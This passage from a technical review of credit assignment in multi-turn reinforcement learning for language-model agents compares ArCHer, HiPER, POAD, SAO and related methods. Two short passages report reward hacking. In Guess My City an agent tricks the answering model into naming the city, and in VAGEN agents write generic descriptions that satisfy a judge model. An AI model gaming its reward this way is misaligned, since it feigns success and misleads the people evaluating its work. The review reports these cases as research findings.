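| Twenty Questions Subset | Plays the same game with 10 words | Same |
| Guess My City | Identifies one of 100 cities with open questions | Same |
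| WebShop | Finds and buys a requested product | 0 to 1, by similarity to the request |

The ArCHer paper compares its method with three other ways of training the same starting model. Token-level PPO discards its episodes after each round of updates. Filtered imitation copies the top 10% of recent episodes. CHAI, an earlier turn-level method adapted to use the same kind of critic as ArCHer, picks the best of five turns written by a frozen model. ArCHer reached the best final performance on the four harder tasks and matched the best alternative on Detective Game. CHAI often improved faster at first and then leveled off, which suggests that training the actor matters in addition to having a good critic. On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 also beat the much larger GPT-3.5 with expert-written prompts.

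The claimed hundredfold gain in sample efficiency comes from one comparison, with PPO on Twenty Questions, and does not apply to filtered imitation or CHAI. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The threshold is also low, since the worst possible score is −20 and plain imitation of the recorded games scored −16.8 in the paper's offline experiments. The listed settings also seem hard to reconcile with this result, because 20 critic-only iterations of 128 episodes would leave ArCHer's actor unchanged for the first 2,560 episodes of this task.

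Even if the factor is accurate, it reflects more than credit assignment. The agent lost a point after every wrong question, so PPO's reward was not limited to the end of the episode, and PPO used GAE with its own critic. Zhang nevertheless cites the result as evidence that PPO with episode-level rewards fails on multi-turn tasks. Much of PPO's disadvantage came from needing at least 1,024 new episodes for each update and being unable to reuse them. A fair test of the turn-level critic would compare it with a token-level critic that learns from the same replay buffer. Zhou and colleagues tried one token-level method with a replay buffer, DQN, but could not get it to score above zero on any task.

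Accurate credit also doesn't help if the reward is wrong. In Guess My City, a small language model answered the agent's questions, and the agent learned to trick it into naming the city. Zhou and colleagues blocked answers that contained the name, but some episodes still ended with the agent repeating a garbled question about London and the other model confirming each time that London was the city.

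There was little evidence on larger models at the time. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned the ten-word game much faster than GPT-2, but it was tried on no other task. ArCHer is still used as a baseline, though. *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a November 2026 paper on agents that can ask for clarification, adapts it to a 7-billion-parameter actor. The model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and the user sees whichever the critic scores higher. Only the critic learns during the first 10 of the 28 iterations, as in the original, but this version adds a penalty that keeps the actor close to its starting point.

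### Learning from a fixed set of episodes

ArCHer also has an offline variant, which learns only from recorded episodes. This removes the main check on the critic, because the agent never tries the turns that $Q$ overrates. When Zhou and colleagues used REINFORCE in this setting on Twenty Questions, the score collapsed to −20.

The offline actor therefore learns only from turns in the data. It imitates all of them, but with different weights, using a method called advantage-weighted regression:

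$$-\exp\big(\beta A(H,a)\big)\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid H, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the three shopping turns get weights of 1.35, 0.90 and 1.49. With $\beta = 10$, they get 20, 0.37 and 55. The weights are always positive, so the model still imitates the poor choice of listing, but less than the other turns. Online ArCHer would make that choice less likely.

The critic changes too. It uses a loss from implicit Q-learning that treats the two directions of error differently:

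$$L^\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q - V.$$

Here $\tau$ is at least 0.5 and is unrelated to the speed of the target networks. When it is above 0.5, the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so $V$ moves from the average of the turn values toward the higher ones. On Twenty Questions, this critic with weighted imitation scored −14.1, compared with −14.5 for an ordinary critic with the same actor and −15.4 for filtered imitation, which imitates only the best episodes. The offline gain over filtered imitation was thus about 1.3 questions per game.

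### GLIDER adds subtasks

*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) reuses this offline recipe almost unchanged and adds another layer of decisions. In its system, GLIDER, a high-level policy proposes a subtask such as "navigate to the kitchen", and a low-level policy takes several actions to complete it. Both policies are the same language model with different prompts. GLIDER's "sentence-level" critic scores a complete subtask or action, while the actor learns token by token.

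The two policies receive different rewards. In one science task, the agent had to find an animal and put it in a box. Its first subtask, finding the animal and focusing on it, took four actions. The high-level policy received the 0.75 points that the environment awarded during those actions, and the low-level policy received 1 for completing the subtask. The method therefore has to assign low-level credit across only a few actions. But the low-level policy receives the same reward for completing a useless subtask, so only the high-level policy learns which subtasks are worth setting.

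In GLIDER, the advantage has a fairly mild effect on the tokens, and most of the training signal is still imitation. GLIDER weights each recorded output by $\exp(A/0.99)$, so an advantage between −1 and 1 gives a weight between 0.36 and 2.75. The shopping turns would get nearly the same weights as with $\beta = 1$ above.

With Llama-3-8B, GLIDER scored 68.34 on unseen variations of ScienceWorld, a text environment for elementary science experiments. The best baseline, ETO, which learns from pairs of better and worse episodes, scored 52.33. On unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, the scores were 75.38 and 64.18. An ablation on ScienceWorld shows where the improvement came from:

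| Training | Without subtasks | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.88 | 50.17 |
| Offline reinforcement learning only | 50.16 | 57.12 |
| Both | 53.94 | 68.34 |

Subtasks add 8.3 points even without reinforcement learning. That part of the gain can't come from better credit assignment, and some of it may come from GPT-4, which divided the demonstrations into subtasks. Reinforcement learning after imitation adds 12.1 points without subtasks and 18.2 with them. The extra 6.1 points fit the idea that credit is easier to assign over shorter stretches, but they could also come from the additional reward for completing subtasks, which the version without subtasks doesn't receive.

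Hu and colleagues did not compare GLIDER with ArCHer or replace its critic with a token-level one, so their experiments provide little evidence about the sentence-level critic itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses subtasks and the same two benchmarks. Its method, STEP-HRL, replaces the full interaction history with a record of completed subtasks and the latest step, which reduces the number of tokens the agent has to process.

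### HiPER decides when to change subgoals

GLIDER used GPT-4 to divide the demonstrations into subtasks. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses the subtask boundaries itself and learns online. At every turn, it writes three blocks: the word KEEP or SWITCH, its current subgoal, and an action. If it writes KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal. Consecutive turns with the same subgoal form a segment.

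HiPER's critic has a shared body and two output heads. $V^{\text{high}}(H)$ predicts the return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(H,g)$ predicts the return while the agent is pursuing subgoal $g$. HiPER uses these predictions to calculate separate advantages for the three blocks, so credit within a turn depends on the kind of decision each block expresses.

The **action** advantage is GAE restricted to one segment. If the segment ends at turn $e$,

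$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(H_k,g), \qquad \hat A_k = \sum_{m=k}^{e} (\gamma\lambda)^{m-k}\,\delta_m.$$

Inside the segment, $V_{\text{next}}$ is the low-level value of the next history. At turn $e$, it is the high-level value, because the agent will then choose a new subgoal.

The **subgoal** advantage treats a whole segment as one long action. For a segment that starts at turn $b$ and is followed by another at turn $b'$, the prediction error is

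$$\delta^{\text{high}}_b = \sum_{m=b}^{b'-1}\gamma^{m-b}r_m + \gamma^{b'-b}V^{\text{high}}(H_{b'}) - V^{\text{high}}(H_b),$$

and GAE combines these errors across segments.

The **switching** advantage compares a new subgoal with the old one, $g_{\text{old}}$, at the same point:

$$\hat A^{\text{switch}}_k = (q_k - p_k)\big(V^{\text{high}}(H_k) - V^{\text{low}}(H_k,g_{\text{old}})\big).$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it kept the subgoal, and $p_k$ is the probability it gave to switching. If a new subgoal is worth 0.6, the old one is worth 0.5, and the agent switches with probability 0.8, then switching receives $0.2 \times 0.1 = +0.02$ and keeping the old subgoal receives $-0.8 \times 0.1 = -0.08$.

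The shopping episode shows what the segment boundary does to actions. Suppose the subgoal is "find a suitable bed" for the first two turns and "buy it" for the third, and that all the critic values are the same as before. At $\lambda = 1$, the credits are:

| Turn | Ordinary GAE | HiPER's action credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 2. Open a listing | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3. Order | +0.4 | +0.4 |

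Unlike ordinary GAE, HiPER stops adding up rewards at the end of the segment and uses the critic's prediction of 0.6 in place of later rewards. With the $\lambda$ of 0.95 that Peng and colleagues used in their experiments, the listing would get +0.28 from ordinary GAE but still −0.1 from HiPER. If the prediction of 0.6 is wrong, though, the eventual success can't correct the credit for actions in the first segment.

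Peng and colleagues prove that the variance of HiPER's action advantage is never higher than ordinary GAE's. This holds because the boundary value replaces the randomness of later segments and the baseline depends on the current subgoal. The proof assumes that both critics are perfect and that $\lambda = 1$, the setting at which ordinary GAE is noisiest. It doesn't cover the subgoal or switching advantages. HiPER's gradient is also unbiased under these assumptions, but a learned critic or a lower $\lambda$ can introduce bias.

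### Prompting or credit assignment?

HiPER had the highest overall success rates in all four main comparisons, which used Qwen2.5 models of two sizes and averaged results over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
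| HiPER | 95.3% | 71.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

GiGPO, the strongest baseline, compares turns that different attempts took from the same state. With the smaller model on WebShop, HiPER's lead over GiGPO is well within the spread between runs, which was 9 points for HiPER. The other leads are clearer. With the larger model on ALFWorld, HiPER passed 80% after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. It did particularly well on tasks with several dependent parts, such as finding two objects and putting both in the right place.

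These comparisons changed the prompt as well as the algorithm. The baselines used ReAct, a standard format in which the agent reasons and then acts, while HiPER used its own format with subgoals. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained the baselines with HiPER's prompt, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Method | ReAct prompt | Subgoal prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.3% | 2.9% | −5.4 |
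| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% | +13.1 |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% | −1.3 |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% | +4.4 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% | – |

The format makes the untrained model worse, but after training it improves PPO by 13.1 points, almost half of the 27.1-point gap between ordinary PPO and HiPER. The remaining 14.0 points seem to come from the new advantages. HiPER's lead over GiGPO shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.2.

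But HiPER's reward also included a penalty that the baselines did not have. Peng and colleagues subtracted a small amount for every turn on which the agent chose KEEP, to stop it from keeping one subgoal for the whole episode. Without this penalty, HiPER's success rate fell from 95.3% to 76.6%, below the 81.3% that PPO reached with the same prompt. Any penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 raised it above 90%.

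HiPER's way of assigning credit therefore has no demonstrated benefit on its own. It may need the penalty because an agent that never switches subgoals has only one segment, so the subgoal advantages can add very little. The penalty could also help simply by giving the agent a strong reason to finish quickly, whether or not it plans well. At the best setting, 0.3 per turn, an agent that kept its subgoal for all 50 permitted turns would lose 15 points, more than the 10 it could earn by succeeding. Training PPO with both the subgoal prompt and the KEEP penalty would help separate these explanations, but Peng and colleagues did not report that run.

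The size of the critic also matters, at least for small models. When Peng and colleagues paired the 1.5-billion-parameter actor with a critic a third of its size, overall success on ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 87.5%, and success on two-object tasks fell from 91.3% to 39.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter actor, overall success was 96.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, close to the 97.4% with a full-size critic.

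## Should rewards be discounted per token or per step?

The two-level methods measure time in turns, but much training code measures it in tokens, and the same discount shrinks a reward far more when applied per token. A discount of 0.99 per token leaves only 0.7% of a reward after 500 tokens, while 0.99 per turn leaves 90% after ten turns. In the software tasks that average 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens, the per-turn discount would leave 53% of the reward and the per-token discount almost nothing. To leave half the reward in these tasks, a per-token discount would have to be about 0.999995.

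Per-token discounting also makes credit depend on how many tokens the agent writes. In the shopping episode, seven tokens follow the search, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the last token of the search gets 93% of the final reward. If the agent wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before each of the next two actions, that share would fall to 12%, even though the search would have helped just as much to find the right bed.

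The discount also applies within a turn, so the first token of a 500-token turn gets 0.7% of the credit that the last token gets. But a long turn often starts with the choice of an approach and ends with a closing bracket, so the bracket gets far more credit than the choice, even though the choice matters more.

### Separate discounts within and between turns

Ren and colleagues' proof that the turn-level and token-level descriptions agree covers only undiscounted rewards. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, worked out what goes wrong with a discount and how to fix it. They use two discounts: $\gamma_w$ between tokens of the same turn, and $\gamma_a$ between one turn and the next. Let $y_{k,1:j}$ be the first $j$ tokens of turn $k$, which has $L_k$ tokens in total. The critic's targets are then

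$$V(H_k, y_{k,1:j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma_w\, V(H_k, y_{k,1:j+1}) & \text{if } j < L_k, \\ r_k + \gamma_a V(H_{k+1}) & \text{if } j = L_k. \end{cases}$$

Ordinary token-level training sets $\gamma_w = \gamma_a$. For an agent that always makes the best choice, the value at token $j$ then falls short of the value of the whole turn by

$$\big(1-\gamma_w^{L_k-j}\big)\, r_k + \gamma_a\big(1-\gamma_w^{L_k+L_{k+1}-j-1}\big)\, Q(H_{k+1}, a_{k+1}),$$

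where $a_{k+1}$ is the best next turn. The first term is the loss on the current turn's reward, which shrinks once for each of the $L_k - j$ tokens still to come. The second is the loss on everything after that, which also shrinks $L_{k+1}-1$ times inside the next turn. Both terms grow with the length of the turns. Both are zero when $\gamma_w = 1$, because 1 to any power is 1.

In the shopping episode, twelve transitions separate the first token from the last, ten within turns and two between turns. If the within-turn discount $\gamma_w$ and the between-turn discount $\gamma_a$ are both 0.95, the first token's return is $0.95^{12} = 0.54$. If $\gamma_w = 1$ and $\gamma_a = 0.95$, it is $0.95^2 = 0.90$, the same as if each turn were a single action.

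Tokens can still get different amounts of credit when $\gamma_w = 1$. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to turn on a television. Suppose "turn on TV" earns +1, "turn off TV" earns −1, and the agent is equally likely to write either. The word "turn" has a value of 0 because it could lead to either result. The word "on" raises the value to +1, so it gets all the credit, and "TV" doesn't change the value. A within-turn discount would reduce the credit for "on" according to how many words happen to follow it.

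### Experiments with POAD

Wen and colleagues built this rule into PPO and called the result POAD. They compared it with NTPO, which is the same algorithm with one discount for all tokens, and TWOSOME, an earlier method that updates each action as a whole and needs a list of permitted actions. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in a simulated kitchen and a simulated household, where actions have 5 to 10 tokens. In a third environment, a CodeLlama model of the same size wrote and debugged programs of up to 128 tokens. They could not test TWOSOME there because there are too many possible programs to list.

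In the kitchen and household environments, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME and NTPO and ended at least as high as TWOSOME. NTPO did worse than POAD, and the gap was larger in the coding environment, as expected from the formula. With a discount of 0.95 per token, the first token of a ten-token action receives 63% of the reward, but the first token of a 128-token program receives only 0.15%. The coding comparison is also the best controlled, because POAD and NTPO had identical settings there, whereas each method's settings were tuned separately in the other two environments.

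The practical benefit on short actions was modest. On six new household tasks, all the trained agents succeeded every time, so their scores differed only because some finished faster. POAD averaged 0.742, NTPO 0.710 and TWOSOME 0.693. If these scores use the training discount of 0.95 per action, POAD finished a little less than one action sooner than NTPO.

Two further tests varied the discounts directly on a household cooking task. In the first, Wen and colleagues kept $\gamma_a$ at 0.95 and lowered $\gamma_w$ from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The gap to POAD widened as $\gamma_w$ fell. The first token of an eight-token action receives 70%, 48%, 21% and 0.8% of the reward under these four settings.

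The second experiment removed the discount between actions. Both POAD and TWOSOME did much worse with $\gamma_a = 1$ than with 0.95, so turning off all discounting doesn't always work. One likely reason is that the cooking task gives a reward of 1 for finishing, no matter when. Without a discount, an agent gains nothing by finishing in 6 actions instead of 40. The discount may also have helped by reducing noise, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

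### ETPO's ablation

In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with a different algorithm, ETPO, which, like POAD, discounts only between turns. ETPO learns an action value for every token and penalizes the model for drifting from its original version.

The task was to write a program that classifies data, with up to five tries per episode to fix errors. The score is the quality of the best program each method found in 500 interactions, averaged over 14 datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

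| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.7965 |
| PPO with the same credit for all tokens in a turn | 0.8005 |
| ETPO with an added discount of 0.99 per token | 0.8015 |
| ETPO with one try per episode | 0.8037 |
| ETPO | 0.8090 |

Adding the per-token discount lowered ETPO's score by 0.0075, more than half of its improvement over the untrained model. Taking away the agent's chance to fix errors lowered it by less. ETPO did better without the per-token discount on 12 of the 14 datasets and tied on the other two.

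The effect is still small in absolute terms, less than the standard deviation across data splits (0.013 for ETPO and 0.016 for the discounted version). That spread matters less than it would with independent samples, because all the methods used the same splits. But one dataset with only 125 examples accounts for about 30% of the difference. The score also measures the best program found, which may depend more on lucky exploration than the average program does.

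Like other token-level critics, ETPO's has the drawback of passing rewards back one token at a time. PPO with shared credit therefore improved faster at first, before ETPO overtook it. A within-turn discount of 1 keeps the reward from shrinking as it passes back through a turn's tokens, but the reward still takes just as long to reach the earlier ones.

### Several agents in a row

*MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to teams of language models, such as a planner that writes an outline and a solver that turns it into an answer. It applies $\gamma_w$ to transitions from one token to the next and $\gamma_a$ to transitions from the team to the environment, with no discount when one agent hands over to another.

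Liao and colleagues also follow the loss through the whole episode instead of two turns. If $R_{k+\ell}$ is the reward $\ell$ environment steps later and $D_\ell$ is the number of within-turn transitions before it, the discounted return falls short by

$$\sum_{\ell \ge 0} \gamma_a^{\ell}\big(1-\gamma_w^{D_\ell}\big) R_{k+\ell}.$$

Suppose the planner writes 200 tokens and the solver 500. With $\gamma_w = 0.99$, the planner's first token gets 0.09% of the reward. If the team adds a verifier that writes another 300 tokens, the share falls to 0.004%, even if the verifier only confirms the answer. With $\gamma_w = 1$, neither the solver nor the verifier reduces the planner's credit.

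They prove that with $\gamma_w = 1$ the loss is zero in every episode and the best policy is the same as when each turn is a single action. With a lower $\gamma_w$, the best policy may change. The proof also shows that the token-level and turn-level values match only at the boundaries of complete turns. Within a turn, the token-level value depends on what the agent has written so far, as in the television example. MARFT scored higher than independently trained agents in all 24 of its comparisons, but Liao and colleagues did not vary the discount, so these results don't show how much the discount mattered.

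### How GAE brings the fade back

Even with a discount of 1, credit can fade with every token, because GAE's decay factor $\lambda$ shrinks the weight of later prediction errors as a discount does. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight halves about every 13.5 tokens.

Unlike a discount, the decay factor doesn't change the goal of training. It is harmless with an exact critic, because the critic's value estimate rises as soon as the agent makes a good decision, so credit doesn't have to be passed back from a later point. If the estimate rises too late, the decay shrinks the credit that reaches the decision.

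Suppose the critic has learned only that the shopping agent succeeds 40% of the time, and predicts 0.4 at every token. When the agent succeeds, the only prediction error is the +0.6 at the end. If each of the three turns had 500 tokens, this error would have to travel back 1,000 tokens to reach the end of the first turn. With $\lambda = 0.95$, almost none of it would arrive. POAD also uses GAE token by token, so setting $\gamma_w = 1$ fully preserves credit for distant tokens only if $\lambda$ is also 1 or the critic is accurate.

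Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, deal with this by running GAE twice. Their system trains vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The first stage works with whole turns. If $V_k$ is the critic's prediction at the end of turn $k$,

$$\delta_k^{\text{turn}} = r_k + \gamma_{\text{turn}} V_{k+1} - V_k, \qquad A_k^{\text{turn}} = \delta_k^{\text{turn}} + \gamma_{\text{turn}}\lambda_{\text{turn}} A_{k+1}^{\text{turn}}.$$

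After the final turn, the next prediction is 0. The second stage gives $A_k^{\text{turn}}$ to the last token of turn $k$ and works backwards through the turn:

$$A_{k,j} = \delta_{k,j} + \gamma_{\text{token}}\lambda_{\text{token}} A_{k,j+1}.$$

Here $\delta_{k,j}$ is the change in the critic's prediction when the agent writes token $j$, combined with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

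$V_k$ already accounts for the text of turn $k$, so with an exact critic and no discount, $A_k^{\text{turn}}$ averages zero. It passes back how much better or worse than expected the later part of the episode went. The token stage measures the effect of the turn's own words.

In the example with the uninformed critic, a turn-level decay of 0.95 gives the end of the first turn a credit of $0.6 \times 0.95^2 = 0.54$, where ordinary GAE gave it none. The second stage then carries this credit back 499 tokens to the start of the turn. The first token gets practically none of it if $\lambda_{\text{token}}$ is also 0.95, but gets the full 0.54 if $\lambda_{\text{token}} = 1$ and there is no token discount. Two-stage GAE therefore prevents long turns from weakening the credit of earlier turns, but how much the credit fades within a turn depends on the token settings.

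### VAGEN's ablation

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two grid puzzles, navigating a simulated home, controlling a robot arm, and reconstructing images as vector graphics. The model averaged 0.76 with ordinary GAE and 0.82 with the full system. But the full system also rewarded the model for correctly describing the current scene and predicting the next one, as judged by another language model.

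Only the vector-graphics experiment changed the estimator without adding that reward, and its score rose from 0.78 to 0.79. This is a weak test of long-range credit because an episode in this task has at most two turns. Episodes in the other tasks are also short, with a maximum of three or four turns.

In the training curves, the two-stage estimator alone gave significant but inconsistent gains on some tasks, and training could become unstable when the intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. The added reward alone helped consistently, and training was most stable with both. A finer estimator seems to need informative rewards to propagate. It can also reinforce the wrong behavior, as agents trained with it were especially prone to writing generic descriptions that satisfied the judge without reflecting the actual scene.

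### Discounted turn returns without a critic

Group Turn Policy Optimization (GTPO), a critic-free method for models that reason with tools, also discounts by turn. It bases a turn's credit on the sum of that turn's reward and the discounted rewards of later turns, normalized within a group of attempts. The number of tokens in a turn therefore does not affect the discount.

Without a critic, however, the discount determines how credit varies between turns. In the shopping episode, a discount of 0.9 per turn gives returns of 0.81 for the search, 0.9 for the weak listing and 1 for the order. Suppose two of five three-turn attempts succeed, and the baseline is the average return at the same turn. The credits are then about +0.49, +0.54 and +0.60. The weak listing gets more credit than the search that saved the attempt, only because it came later.

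Discounting returns by turn makes more sense when each turn has its own reward. If a program crashes in the eighth turn, the mistake is more likely to be in that turn or the one before than in the first. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the seventh turn receives 90% of the penalty for the crash and the first receives 48%. This is still a guess about the cause, and a bad one if the agent misread the problem at the start.

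### Discounting to shorten reasoning

A discount can also encourage shorter text, since long reasoning takes time and money. Discounted reinforcement learning for concise reasoning uses a discount for this purpose, and SHAPE, a method for training reasoning models, uses a discount that depends on length.

In the simplest version, a correct answer of $L$ tokens earns $\gamma^L$ and a wrong one earns 0. The gradient from one correct answer is

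$$\gamma^L \sum_{j=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

so every token has the same weight. Shortening the reasoning doesn't require giving early tokens less credit. That fade appears because standard implementations discount each token's return from its own position and leave out the extra factor of $\gamma^j$ in the exact gradient. A designer can therefore put the length preference into the reward and leave the discount in the advantage estimator at 1.

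With a per-token discount $\gamma$, writing $n$ more tokens increases the expected discounted reward only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than $\gamma^{-n}$. Suppose a model could guess now and be right 30% of the time, or reason for another 10,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the expected discounted reward for the longer attempt is $0.8 \times 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.29$, slightly less than the 0.3 for guessing. A discount that barely affects short answers can therefore train a model to give up too soon on a promising approach when the problem is one where persistence helps most.

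Discounting also treats failures differently than a fixed penalty per token does. If a wrong answer earns 0, it earns 0 at any length, so the discount gives a model no reason to stop early on a hopeless problem, while a fixed penalty does. If a wrong answer earns −1, the discount rewards stalling, because the loss shrinks as the response gets longer. The coding tasks for POAD and ETPO gave −1 for a program that did not run, so a per-token discount there favors shorter programs when they work and longer ones when they crash.

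In GRPO, a weaker discount doesn't reduce the pressure to be brief on easy problems unless the algorithm skips dividing by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the undiscounted rewards are equal and produce no update. Discounting gives shorter successes slightly higher rewards, and the division makes that small difference as large as the difference between right and wrong. For example, in a group of two correct answers with 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether $\gamma$ is 0.9999 or 0.999999.

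### Choosing a discount

Training on mathematics and other single-turn tasks commonly uses no discount, and GRPO with an outcome-only reward has no discount term. This is the right choice when only accuracy matters. Responses have a maximum length, so the total reward stays finite without a discount. The training goal also matches the success rate on the test, but the training signal is noisier than it would be with a discount.

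For tasks with several turns, the best-supported per-token discount is $\gamma_w = 1$. Lower values make credit depend on wording, and they performed worse in both the POAD and ETPO experiments. VETTA, from Chen and colleagues, also uses a discount of 1 per token, with 0.95 per turn.

The right discount between turns depends on the task. A value below 1 is justified when extra actions have a downside that the reward leaves out, as in the household tasks. The value must also suit the length of the episode, since a discount of 0.95 leaves 74% of the reward after 6 actions but only 4% after 64. At 0.95, a clarifying question increases the expected discounted reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5.3% of its current value. If the agent should take as many turns as it needs, $\gamma_a = 1$ is the better starting point.

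A per-token discount is justified only when the designer wants the model to use fewer tokens. Even then, a fixed penalty per token is easier to control if the model should also give up quickly on problems it can't solve.

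## Should all tokens in a turn receive the same credit?

A critic that predicts at every token can give different credit to tokens in the same turn. A critic that predicts once per turn gives them all the same credit, but it has far fewer predictions to get wrong. Some experiments have favored the first design and others the second, and several methods from 2026 combine them.

### The whole turn as one action

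Turn-PPO uses the critic's prediction once per turn, at the last token of the environment's message, just before the model responds. It runs GAE over these predictions and gives the whole response the resulting advantage. It also clips whole turns, using the product of a response's token ratios as a single ratio. If an update has already pushed that ratio too far, the entire turn stops contributing to the gradient. Turn-PPO needs the same amount of compute as token-level PPO because the network does the same computations.

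Li and colleagues compared Turn-PPO with GRPO and token-level PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. The figures are average rewards:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
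| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO did best in all five settings. It beat token-level PPO by 19% and 29% on Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, where the averages have no measure of spread between runs.

Li and colleagues think GRPO collapses partly because it gives every turn the same credit. They tried to prevent the collapses by no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and putting more distinct questions in each batch. The last change delayed the collapse, and the other two didn't help. But token-level PPO didn't collapse either, so the stability seems to come from having a critic, not from using the turn as the unit.

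Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO could come from its lower decay factor $\lambda$, which reduces noise from later turns. Li and colleagues tuned the discount and $\lambda$ for Turn-PPO, settling on 0.99 and 0.9, but fixed both at 1 for token-level PPO because even slightly lower values would make early tokens "effectively invisible". A token-level critic could get the same noise reduction by using separate decay factors for turns and tokens.

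### A prediction at every token

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method for long agent tasks that uses a token-level critic. In asynchronous training, the trainer updates the model while other attempts are still running. GRPO fits this badly because it can't calculate a group's advantages until the slowest attempt has finished, and by then the faster attempts come from an outdated policy. SAO instead makes one attempt per prompt and uses its critic for the baseline.

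The critic predicts a value at every token the model writes. GAE skips the environment's text and connects the last token of one turn directly to the first token of the next, so the critic never has to estimate a value partway through a web page. Much of the work went into training the critic, which is pretrained extensively and then updated twice for every policy update. Its attention layers stay frozen because their gradients were unstable.

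These details matter a lot. Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. The full method scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on the harder BeyondAIME. With one critic update instead of two, the scores fell to 95.0% and 69.8%, and without frozen attention they were 90.6% and 74.5%. Replacing the critic with the average of recent rewards for the same prompt reduced the scores to 79.8% and 55.3%. GRPO with SAO's clipping rule scored 93.5% and 70.8%.

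Hou and colleagues also tried two turn-level versions of the critic. Both give every token in a turn the same advantage. One takes the average of the token predictions as the turn's value, and the other takes the prediction at the final token. After 400 training steps, the token-level critic was ahead on both benchmarks:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level, average prediction | 85.8% | 60.5% |
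| Turn-level, final prediction | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Token-level | 89.8% | 66.8% |

They attribute the token-level version's higher scores to the finer signal its critic provides on long reasoning. This is plausible because one turn of mathematical reasoning may contain a wrong approach, the discovery of the mistake and the correction, and equal credit reinforces all of it if the answer is right. The gap over the better turn-level version is 2.5 points on AIME, which is less than one of its 30 problems, and 4.0 points on BeyondAIME. Changing how the critic trains while keeping tokens as the unit moved the scores by similar amounts.

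Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on SAO as interns at the Chinese company Z.ai, report that it was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2. This open model has 750 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Its agent training therefore relied on a critic instead of comparing groups of attempts, as GRPO does. This is good evidence that a token-level critic is practical at that scale, but the published comparison with turn-level critics used only the 30-billion-parameter model.

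### Why the two comparisons disagree

The experiments differ in many ways besides the unit of credit:

| | Turn-PPO's comparison | SAO's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 30 billion, 3 billion active |
| Turns | Mostly short replies | Long reasoning between uses of Python |
| Critic pretraining | None described | Extensive |
| Clipping unit | Changes together with the critic | Single tokens, no change described |
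| Decay | Fixed at 1 for tokens, tuned for turns | Scaled to episode length for both |
| Where the critic values a turn | Before it starts | Within the turn or at its end |

SAO's comparison controls for decay much better. It sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the token-level version and the number of turns in the others. In a long episode, the final prediction error therefore has about half its full weight in the credit given to the first token or turn, whichever unit is used. SAO also appears to use the same clipping rule in every version, whereas Turn-PPO changes the clipping along with the credit.

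Neither paper varies turn length while keeping everything else fixed. Turn-PPO's smallest lead over token-level PPO, 0.01, came in the one setting with very long reasoning, which hints that turn length matters. Model size is a less convincing explanation because Turn-PPO's lead on Sokoban was larger with the 7-billion-parameter model than with the 3-billion-parameter one, though both models are much smaller than SAO's.

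Pretraining could also help a token-level critic more than a turn-level one, because the token-level critic has to learn thousands of values from each result. Hou and colleagues do not report a run without pretraining, or say whether they pretrained the turn-level critics on those critics' own targets.

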